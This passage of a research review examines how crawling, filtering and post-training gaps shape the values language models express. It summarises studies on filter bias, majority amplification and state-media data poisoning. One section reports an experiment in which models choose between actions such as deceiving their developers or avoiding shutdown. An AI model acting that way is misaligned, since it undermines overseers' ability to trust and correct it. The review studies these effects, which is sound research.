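The full analysis found at least 50 documents for every combination of 19 regions and 14 types of cultural content, such as values, knowledge and social relations, but that is a very low threshold for a corpus of 30.9 billion documents. The content labels are also unreliable. When two people labelled 100 topics by hand, they agreed only slightly more often than chance. They reached an agreed answer on 85 of the topics, and the automatic method matched it for 22% of those.

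Even so, the labels show that pages in one language cover different subjects in different countries. The researchers measured this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two places have the same mix of subjects. It was 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and 0.071 between Indian and American English. Between two random halves of a single place's pages, it was usually below 0.002. Adding more Arabic or English to a corpus can therefore leave a particular country's concerns as scarce as before.

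### Oral cultures and borrowed text

In an oral culture, people pass on history, law and advice mainly by speaking. An elder might settle a quarrel over land with a proverb, and those present learn a rule about fairness that no one writes down. People in such a community may be literate and own phones. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone, but only 32% of the population uses the internet. Many people can therefore discuss family matters by phone without creating any text.

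Recordings preserve some of this, but they produce little text compared with a training corpus. At 150 words a minute, transcribing Te Hiku's 1,000 hours of Māori would give about nine million words, or roughly 150 books of median length. A transcript also loses the speaker's tone and often the occasion, which may determine whether a proverb is a rebuke or a joke. Researchers can collect more through fieldwork with people who do not write (covered in a later section).

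When a language has few writers, text by outsiders can make up much of what a crawler finds in it. Missionaries and Bible societies have translated scripture into thousands of languages, and in some of them scripture is among the longest texts online. While searching C4 for African American Language, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025, *Data Caricatures*) came across a likely example. Their software picked out a Hawaiian Creole passage about Yahweh and a king's family that appears to come from a Bible translation. A model that learned Hawaiian Creole mainly from such passages would learn the language's words for shame and marriage from stories set in the ancient Near East.

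A congregation that has used a translation of scripture for generations may regard the teachings as its own, and a model that ignored them would misrepresent its members. But scripture contains few arguments among neighbours about how to apply those teachings, and it leaves out people in the community who hold other beliefs.

Translated web pages can be more misleading. An American article about dating still contains American advice after software translates it into Yoruba, but it counts as Yoruba text just as an essay by someone in Ibadan does. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and region. In 34% of them, one website supplied more than half the documents. In 83, every document came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations.

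Translated text makes the gap in a small language's data harder to see. A translated page looks like the view of a speaker who never gave one, whereas an unanswered survey question leaves a visible blank. An analyst who gave the language more weight to make up for its lack of text might mostly be giving more weight to outsiders' views.

### Text that filters discard

Crawlers collect some text that filters then remove before training. A filter that keeps text resembling approved examples can remove spam, but it can also remove writing by people who write differently, whatever their views.

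Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The filter scores each document from 0 to 1, and OpenAI was more likely to keep documents with higher scores.

The researchers ran their copy on 910,000 articles published from 2010 to 2019 by 1,410 U.S. high school newspapers. School newspapers suited the study because each has a known address, which the researchers could match to census data. They then compared average scores at 968 schools and estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

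Schools in entirely rural counties scored 6.9 percentage points lower than schools in entirely urban ones. A doubling of local home values raised the score by 1 point, as did an increase of 17 points in the share of adults with degrees. An urban school where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000 has a predicted score about 13 points higher than a rural school where the figures are 15% and $100,000. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural newspapers scored well.

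Subject and style mattered more within the opinion pages. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that didn't. People often use these words when they explain what they believe and how they live, so the filter may remove some of the most informative text about values.

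The scores were also a poor measure of other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English exam, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

*AboutMe* covers more filters and a much wider range of writers. Lucy and colleagues took sites from 24 Common Crawl snapshots between 2020 and 2023, and paired each site's description of its creator with another page from the same site. From the descriptions, they extracted the creator's interests, occupation and location. This gave a country for 63% of sites, compared with 10% using only country endings in web addresses, such as ".uk". They tested ten filters on the paired pages: five methods of scoring quality, a set of rules from DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, and four programs for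 recognising English.

The Gopher rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. Many fashion pages consisted of product names and pictures, so removing them probably excluded few opinions. Differences between occupations are clearer evidence that filters affect people unequally. When the researchers used the copy of GPT-3's filter to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of those by home inspectors. When they kept only the highest-scoring 10%, 38% of pages by news correspondents remained.

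The differences involving religion don't all point the same way. One program for recognising English gave unusually high scores to pages by self-described Christians. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, 32% of the Christians' pages remained. But the Gopher rules removed only 16% of pages by self-described atheists, one of the lowest rates for any group. Both filters tend to keep long passages of ordinary prose, and Christians and atheists may both write more of them than jewellery designers do.

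The language tests removed pages from Asia at the highest rate, even after the researchers allowed for differences in subject. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Sometimes it mistook the names of people and places for another language. Other pages mixed English with Chinese or another language, as many bilingual people do.

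Surprisingly, the filters in the study tended to favour individuals over organisations. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Filtering may therefore slightly offset the dominance of organisations on the web, even though it favours some individuals over others.

### African American Language in newer corpora

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, which many but not all African Americans use. Deas and colleagues looked for it in 12 English pretraining corpora, including several from 2024. They counted a document as AAL if that was its most likely variety according to a classifier trained on tweets.

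| Corpus | Share of documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, with little filtering | 0.18% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

A simple rule can affect one group much more than others. C4's list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American Language (AAL). The list was meant to remove offensive text, and some of what it removed was offensive. But the rule also removes pages that contain a banned word only because the author was swearing among friends.

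The true shares are probably lower than the table suggests. Three native speakers of AAL, all with training in linguistics, checked 1,054 documents from C4. Even in the best-performing range of classifier scores, only 45% of the texts had recognisable features of AAL. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. Of the texts in the filtered C4 that had such features, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating AAL in advertisements.

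The annotators also rated 25% of the AAL texts in the filtered corpus as reinforcing stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure should carry little weight. They agreed much more in their judgements about native speakers. As with text about the Amish, a corpus can contain a recognisable imitation of a community but few of its members' own words.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAL texts and texts in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave lower scores to AAL. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so favoring text that resembles an encyclopedia doesn't always put AAL at a disadvantage.

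When Deas and colleagues compared sources of African American Language (AAL), 11 of the filters scored transcripts of recorded conversations higher than song lyrics or tweets, but the web has few transcripts of ordinary conversation. They therefore suspect that the choice of sources affects AAL's share more than the filters do. Including more AAL also has risks, because developers might collect it without speakers' consent or build models that caricature them. In one study they cite, African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, but a model can learn to understand AAL without answering in it.

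Developers have partly replaced the filters from 2019 to 2021. Newer filters often use a language model's ratings of pages, as FineWeb-Edu does for educational value. Developers also choose filters by training small models on the text each filter keeps and comparing the models' scores on standard tests. This makes the selection less dependent on resemblance to Wikipedia, but it favours text that helps models answer exam questions. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined 11 text benchmarks in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* and found that American conventions made up 62% to 94% of the spellings, dates, times and units they could classify.

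Some older rules also survive in new pipelines. FineWeb's developers, for example, reused rules from C4. AAL makes up a very small share of FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb, which suggests that newer filters can be at least as selective as the old ones. FineWeb-Edu's developers wanted educational pages, so this doesn't make it a bad corpus for that purpose, but it is a poor source of everyday speech and opinion.

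### How modest losses compound

A community can lose some text at every stage and end up with very little. Suppose a country has a city community and a hill community, and each person who writes publishes one page. The table starts with 100,000 people from each community and uses invented rates to show the share who remain at each stage, out of those who passed the previous one.

| Stage | City: share kept | City: people left | Hill: share kept | Hill: people left |
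|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the internet | 90% | 90,000 | 70% | 70,000 |
| Publishes a page | 20% | 18,000 | 15% | 10,500 |
| A crawler stores it | 60% | 10,800 | 45% | 4,725 |
| It passes the language test | 95% | 10,260 | 80% | 3,780 |
| It passes the quality rules | 75% | 7,695 | 68% | 2,570 |
| It passes the quality classifier | 40% | 3,078 | 30% | 771 |

At no stage is a city person more than a third more likely to remain than a hill person. Yet by the end, a city person is four times as likely to have a page in the corpus. The gap is the product of the ratios at each stage:

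(90/70) × (20/15) × (60/45) × (95/80) × (75/68) × (40/30) ≈ 4.0

If hill people make up 20% of the country, they supply only 5.9% of the corpus. Suppose 70% of city people and 20% of hill people endorse a norm, and the people whose text remains in the corpus are typical of their communities. True support is 60%, but support in the corpus is 67%. A developer who looked at only one stage might reasonably decide its effect was too small to matter.

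Multiplying rates in this way is valid only if each rate applies to the pages that survived the earlier stages. Lucy and colleagues tested every filter separately, so their removal rates can't be combined this way. A page that mixes English and Chinese may fail both a language test and a quality test, but a pipeline can remove it only once. If two filters mostly remove the same pages, together they will remove fewer pages than you would calculate by multiplying their separate rates.

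Better filters would narrow the gap shown in the table. If the last three stages kept the same share of pages from both communities, the gap would fall from 4.0 to 2.3. The rest would come from differences in who is online, who publishes and which pages a crawler finds. Improving the filters would still be worthwhile because developers can do it without bringing more people online. Cultural content also declines at a later stage, post-training, which the next section covers.

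The 771 hill people who remain may also be unusual for their community. They have internet access, publish on sites that others link to, and write in a style that the filters accept. If their views are also closer to those of city people, giving hill people their proper weight would correct only part of the error, as in the earlier example of two communities.

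## How gaps in training text change what a model values

In the example of the city and hill communities, 60% of people supported a norm, but support in the corpus was 67% because crawlers and filters had left out most of the hill people's text. A model trained on that corpus may endorse the norm even more often. Pretraining tends to reproduce the proportions in the text, but later training and the software that picks each word can make the model endorse the norm almost every time.

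### How a model learns proportions

Suppose a share p of the documents that address a question endorse a norm and the rest reject it. If a model gives endorsement a probability of q, its average loss (the quantity that pretraining lowers) is

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The pretraining loss is smallest when the probability a model gives to endorsing a norm equals the share of training documents that endorse it. If 70% of documents endorse the norm, the loss is 0.61 for a model that gives endorsement a probability of 0.7, 0.69 for one that gives it 0.5, and 1.39 for one that gives it 0.99. Pretraining therefore penalises a model heavily for being too sure of the majority view.

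A gap in the text directly skews these probabilities. In the earlier example of communities A and B, if every writer contributed equally, the model would learn the 69.5% support for the norm among writers rather than the 65% support in the population.

Real models follow this rule only roughly, partly because the wording of a question can resemble one part of the corpus more than another. A question phrased like a post on a parenting forum may get answers that reflect the balance of views on that forum, even if the balance is different in the rest of the corpus.

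### How answers exaggerate the majority

When a model writes an answer, software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, t, can sharpen these probabilities first. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them a probability of p, the chance of drawing that answer becomes

p^(1/t) / (p^(1/t) + (1 − p)^(1/t))

At a temperature of 1, a 70/30 split stays at 70/30. At 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities to give 0.49 and 0.09, so the split becomes about 84/16. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most likely answer and the split becomes 100/0.

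The temperature also affects how much a gap in the text matters. For the country of A and B, the table compares the norm above with one that 55% of A and nobody in B endorses. This second norm has the support of 49.5% of the population but 54.4% of writers.

| Text the model learns from | Endorses at t = 1 | Endorses at t = 0.5 | Endorses if it always gives its likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
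| First norm, everyone writes | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| First norm, actual writers | 69.5% | 84% | 100% |
| Second norm, everyone writes | 49.5% | 49% | 0% |
| Second norm, actual writers | 54.4% | 59% | 100% |

The gap distorts the text by about five percentage points in both cases. At a temperature of zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, this distortion changes none of the model's answers about the first norm but reverses all of its answers about the second. A researcher who tests models only at this temperature will therefore miss most gaps and find that a few have very large effects.

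Preference optimisation can exaggerate majorities further. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model likelier to give the kind they prefer, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out where this leads if training reaches its optimum. With two possible answers, the odds of the first are

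final odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and the starting model is equally likely to give either. With β at 0.1, the final model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Without any penalty, even a 51/49 split eliminates the minority's answer, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out.

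Because p counts only raters, a community that supplies no raters has no influence on it, however much its members write.

Some exaggeration of majority preferences is useful. In one popular set of comparisons, raters disagree with each other 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. Following the majority helps correct such errors. This is a good reason to follow it when one answer really is better, but a weak one for questions such as how strictly to bring up a child.

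Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts. One part, with weight α, rewards variety, and the other keeps answers likely under the starting model. The exponent in the formula becomes 1/α, so setting α to 1 would preserve the raters' proportions if the starting model gave each answer equal probability. In practice, answer quality fell at high values of α, and an intermediate value worked best.

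### Do models share the leanings of their training text?

Ceron and colleagues looked for a link between real corpora and the models trained on them. They sampled documents from six datasets used to train three families of models. Two language models then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
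| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 4.46 |

Only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training ones leaned left or right. In a test on news, the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

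These ratios don't show that right-leaning people are missing from the data. Whether they are missing depends on the target population and on how much each side writes. News sites that refuse AI crawlers are unlikely to have caused the skew, since left-leaning outlets refuse them more often than right-leaning ones do.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the documents with the models' stances on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare. They scored each dataset's stance on an issue as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. The models' stances came from their answers to the 239 policy statements described earlier. The average correlation between the two sets of stances was 0.88.

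That figure is an average over seven model-dataset pairings, and each pairing has only eight data points, one per issue. Five of the pairings involve versions of OLMo 3. For Pythia and The Pile, the correlation was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be close to zero.

A high correlation means that a model leans furthest on the issues where its training text leans furthest. It doesn't measure exaggeration, because a model that doubled every leaning in the text would still have a perfect correlation. The stances in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so OLMo 3 would probably match Falcon's training text nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that changing the text would change the model.

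### Experiments that add text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They gave two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra pretraining on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then scored the models on the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to place a respondent on social and economic scales that each run from −10 to 10.

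Further training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were far smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Feng and colleagues take the small shifts as a sign that the leanings from a model's original pretraining are hard to change.

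Researchers trained versions of RoBERTa with different political leanings to detect hate speech. The versions had similar overall accuracy but differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups. An average score can therefore hide how skewed training text affects those groups.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that a small amount of text can have a large effect. They gave Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, extra pretraining on one of three collections:

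- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- a random sample of other Chinese web pages

The models then went through standard post-training in English, and the researchers asked them in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. The model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on the other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes and the model trained on scripted news answered no. The scripted news and the other state-controlled news covered similar events, so the choice of topics can't explain why scripted news had a larger effect.

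The effect also spread to questions in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, according to the website where Waight and colleagues present the six studies.

Scripted text is already common in some parts of the web. In the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus, 1.64% of documents matched state-coordinated news. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the copied text.

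These results suggest that when a community is missing, the text that remains can matter as much as the absence. Waight and colleagues point out that states flood the web with their own text and censor criticism, and that each tactic makes the other more effective. Small languages are especially exposed to this. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A developer who collected more Uyghur text without checking its source could end up giving governments more weight.

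### An experiment that removes text

Removing text and training again takes more compute than adding text to a finished model, but it is closer to what happens when a community is missing from the data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed a whole subject from a corpus to test whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI make models behave badly.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced the removed text with repeats of other documents. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown.

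On questions based on articles about AI safety, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained without text about AI. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. Removing text on a subject can therefore greatly change what a model favours on that subject.

Adding text had an even larger effect. When the researchers kept all the ordinary text and added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the total, the misaligned share fell from 45% to 9% on questions based on articles. They had written an unusually large number of documents for those questions, about 2,800 for each. But the share also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, for which they had written none.

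Timing also mattered. When the researchers added a tenth as much synthetic text, all near the end of training, the effect after post-training was almost as strong. The misaligned share was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the synthetic text was spread throughout training. The overall proportions of a corpus therefore don't fully predict a model's values, because text from late in training can have more influence.

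The results for missing communities could be quite different. Tice and colleagues removed text about a subject, regardless of who wrote it, and they removed 9% of the corpus, far more than most missing communities would supply. Training was also too expensive to repeat, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance between runs.

### Does post-training set a model's values instead?

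A developer might object that gaps in web text hardly matter, because post-training comes last. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view. The researchers post-trained four base models, which had only been pretrained, and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics at regular points during the process. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

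Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the choice of data largely determined how. After one Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Each shift matched the most common stance in its dataset. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

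Preference optimisation then changed stances much less. On abortion and immigration, most stances moved by 11 points or less under each of three methods. On climate change, however, supportive answers rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another, which is too much to fit Bhatia and colleagues' description of the changes as minimal.

They traced the generally small changes to the two standard datasets they used, in which the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style and length and seldom in values. To test this explanation, they wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO made supportive answers about immigration 53 points more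 likely. A method that keeps the model closer to its starting version still changed almost nothing. The extreme majorities in Slocum and colleagues' formula are therefore most likely to appear when raters compare answers that differ in values, which they may rarely do.

*Value Drifts* shows that fine-tuning can change a model's values, but it doesn't rule out an effect from pretraining, because Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues did vary it, then gave all their models the same post-training, and some differences remained. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on more text about well-behaved AI.

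The two stages can also interact in unexpected ways. Tice and colleagues trained another model on extra documents about badly behaved AI. On the article questions, it chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often afterwards. This may be because post-training can more easily target a behaviour the model has already learned to represent. If so, a model that has read little by a community might also respond differently to later training meant to include that community's values.

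Two other studies suggest that models get much of what they use to make moral judgements from pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks inside models for patterns that correspond to five moral concerns, such as loyalty and respect for authority. The patterns were present after pretraining, and post-training rearranged them. But a model can have a pattern for respect for authority that has little effect on its answers.

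*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traces phrases in OLMo 2's moral answers to matching passages in its training data. Most matches came from pretraining, although later stages supplied a larger share for languages other than English. This is weak evidence that pretraining shaped the answers, because there is so much more pretraining text that it would probably supply most of the matches even if post-training had determined the model's values.

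Post-training data can also carry over gaps from web text. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which was trained on web text. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leaned the same way as its pretraining data on all eight policy issues, and significantly further on five. A developer who relies on such data to correct the web's leanings may strengthen them instead.

### What happens when post-training data are unbalanced

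In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a known imbalance. They chose survey questions from OpinionQA on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers: 200 for political parties, 156 for levels of education and 104 for religion. They set some questions aside and rewrote each of the others in 25 ways to make training data.

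For each pair of groups, they made eleven datasets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained three base models with seven to eight billion parameters along five paths:

- supervised fine-tuning alone
- fine-tuning, then DPO
- fine-tuning, then GRPO
- fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO
- fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO

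Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model gives several answers to the same question and training favours those with above-average rewards. In the main comparison, every stage before the last used balanced data, so any imbalance came from the final stage.

The researchers counted how often a model gave each group's majority answer and calculated

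agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose 70% of the training examples take group 1's side, and the trained model gives group 1's answer to 90 of 100 questions and group 2's to the other 10. Its agreement with group 1 is 0.9, up from 0.7 in the training data, so it has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

On questions that the training data covered, all five training paths amplified the imbalance in all three models. The path mattered more than the model or the groups. Paths that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least, especially when DPO came just before it. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from.

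The amplification remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of their most likely answers, so it wasn't just an effect of always picking the top answer. It also remained when they mixed ordinary tasks into the opinion data. A model therefore seems less likely to learn the proportions in its data during this kind of training than during pretraining.

On questions outside the training data, the models still moved towards the side with more examples, but less strongly. Most of the change happened as that side's share rose from 30% to 70%. A small amount of opinion data can therefore affect a model's answers to questions its developers never considered.

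When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they amplified the imbalance less, and their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. They still learned the imbalance, so a group with 20% of the examples remained a small minority in the answers.

The researchers also tested whether further training could undo a preference. They started with eleven versions of a Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and gave each one more training on every mixture. The results depended heavily on the method:

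- **A second round of fine-tuning** made every version neutral when between 40% and 60% of the new examples took each side.
- **DPO** left the models close to their old preferences when the new data were balanced. To make a strongly partisan model neutral, it needed a clear majority of examples from the other side.
- **Some paths that included GRPO** couldn't make certain versions neutral with any mixture.

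A developer therefore can't assume that balanced data will produce a balanced model. Fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning followed by DPO were the two most controllable training paths, but they were also among those that amplified imbalances most.

Even a successful correction left traces of the earlier preference. The researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Among models with two stages of training, those that had been neutral throughout switched answers on 58% of the relevant questions. Those that had started out partisan and later become neutral switched on only 5% to 7%, though both kinds of model would look equally neutral in an ordinary test.

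Preferences also passed from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had partisan "teacher" models answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, on school mathematics, general knowledge and the meaning of pronouns, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' opinions in every combination tested, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Developers often train one model on another's answers, so an imbalance could spread well beyond the model that first learned it.

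This experiment is the most direct evidence so far on how the proportions of opinions in training data shape a model's values, but its setting is artificial. Real post-training data rarely consists of survey answers, and the experiment uses each group's majority answer even when many members disagree with it. It also varies only the post-training data, so it can't show what happens to a community that is missing from pretraining.

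### How much culture is left in post-training data

A model has few chances to learn a community's values during post-training if the data rarely touch on that community's way of life. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. They counted an item as cultural if it involved, for example, a region's customs, food, holidays or social preferences. The table shows one dataset per stage, with the share of mathematics calculated from their counts.

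| Stage | Dataset | Items with cultural content | Items about mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | under 0.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 42% |
| Preference optimisation | UltraFeedback | 18% | 4% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 89% |

Sahu and colleagues' totals show a larger share of cultural content in the preference data than in the fine-tuning data, although they state the reverse and describe a steady decline from stage to stage. The share does fall within most subjects, for example from 49% to 36% in the humanities and arts. But the fine-tuning data have a lower overall share because they contain so much mathematics, which has little cultural content.

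The drop after pretraining is probably real, but the sampling and labelling exaggerate it. The researchers took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each of the other languages, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in the corpus. They also labelled whole pages from pretraining but only the prompts from post-training, and a long page is more likely than a prompt to mention a festival or a local dish.

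The labels are rough. The researchers compared them with human judgements using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The score for whether and how an item was cultural was 0.27 in English and ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. People didn't agree much with one another either, scoring from 0.24 to 0.57. The labels may be good enough to detect a fall from 65% to 12%, but small differences between datasets mean little.

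Post-training data can contain much more cultural content. In the Aya dataset, which volunteers around the world wrote for fine-tuning, 68% of items had cultural content. In PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, the figure was 50%.

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether their labels could help a model learn more from the same data. They added labels for culture, place, language, subject and task to the fine-tuning examples of a small multilingual model. Compared with training on the same examples without labels, this raised accuracy by 8 points on NormAd, which tests judgements about social norms in different countries, and by 6 points on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. Accuracy fell by 1 point on BLEnD, which tests everyday cultural knowledge. Because the researchers added all the labels at once, the gains can't be attributed to the culture labels alone.

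Fine-tuning an existing model on the cultural examples worked less well. It raised the NormAd score by 0.2 points and lowered a mathematics score by 5. None of these tests measures a model's default values.

### The missing experiment

Experiments show that adding or removing text on a subject can change what a model favours, and that post-training can amplify an imbalance of opinion. The evidence linking the balance of views in a whole corpus to the balance in the model is correlational. No published study appears to have removed one community's text from a corpus, retrained a model and measured the change in its values.

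Fan and colleagues measured how excluding sites that refuse AI crawlers affects a model's performance. They then also removed every site on a list of 1,158 news publishers and trained another model from scratch. That model averaged 42.6% on general knowledge, compared with 42.5% for the model trained on everything, but they didn't test the models' values.

Their data also show that a source is hard to remove completely. Before they excluded the sites that refuse, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from The New York Times. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, largely because other sites had republished the articles.

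The full experiment is missing partly because it would be expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Waight and colleagues rejected retraining on different mixtures as too expensive. A community's text is also hard to find and remove. A blocklist can find most pages about AI, but pages seldom record their author's community.

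The effect might also be too small to detect unless researchers chose the questions carefully. Suppose a community supplies 1% of the text on a subject, and its support for a norm is 50 points below the average for all the text. Removing its text would raise support in the remainder by only about half a point. If it supplied 20% of the text, the rise would be 12.5 points. Researchers would therefore get the best test by choosing a community that wrote much of the text on a disputed subject, then asking the model about that subject without naming the community.

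Further training a finished model on a missing community's text would be a cheaper test, but it could be misleading. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that text has more influence when it comes late in training, so the test might overstate the effect the same text would have had as an ordinary part of the corpus.

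## Whose values current models express

Researchers have also put survey questions to many finished models and compared the answers with people's. These audits work even for commercial models whose training data is secret. They can show whose views a model's answers resemble, but they reveal little about which part of its training produced the resemblance.

A 2024 study by Tao and colleagues set the pattern for many later audits. They asked five GPT models ten survey questions, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride, and compared the answers with averages from 107 countries (described in Nguyen and Ahmad, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, 2026). The models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which Tao and colleagues attributed to the training data. When they named a country in the prompt, later GPT versions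 gave answers closer to that country's own for 71% to 81% of countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) had models play individual survey respondents from Egypt and the United States. They also introduced "anthropological prompting". *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains that this method gives the model some cultural context and a way of reasoning about it before it answers.

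### Measuring the distance to a country

Suppose a survey asks how important religion is, with four options from "very important" to "not at all important". In one country, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose these options, in order. A model's answers split 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. To turn the model's distribution into the country's, 30% of the answers have to move from the second option to the first, 40% from the third to the second, and 20% from the fourth to the third. These add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.9, so the alignment score described earlier is 1 − 0.9/3, or 0.70.

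*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) averages this score over 144 questions from the World Values Survey. High scores are easy to get, since a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.83 against the country above. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 for every country in the study, so a difference of a few hundredths can matter.

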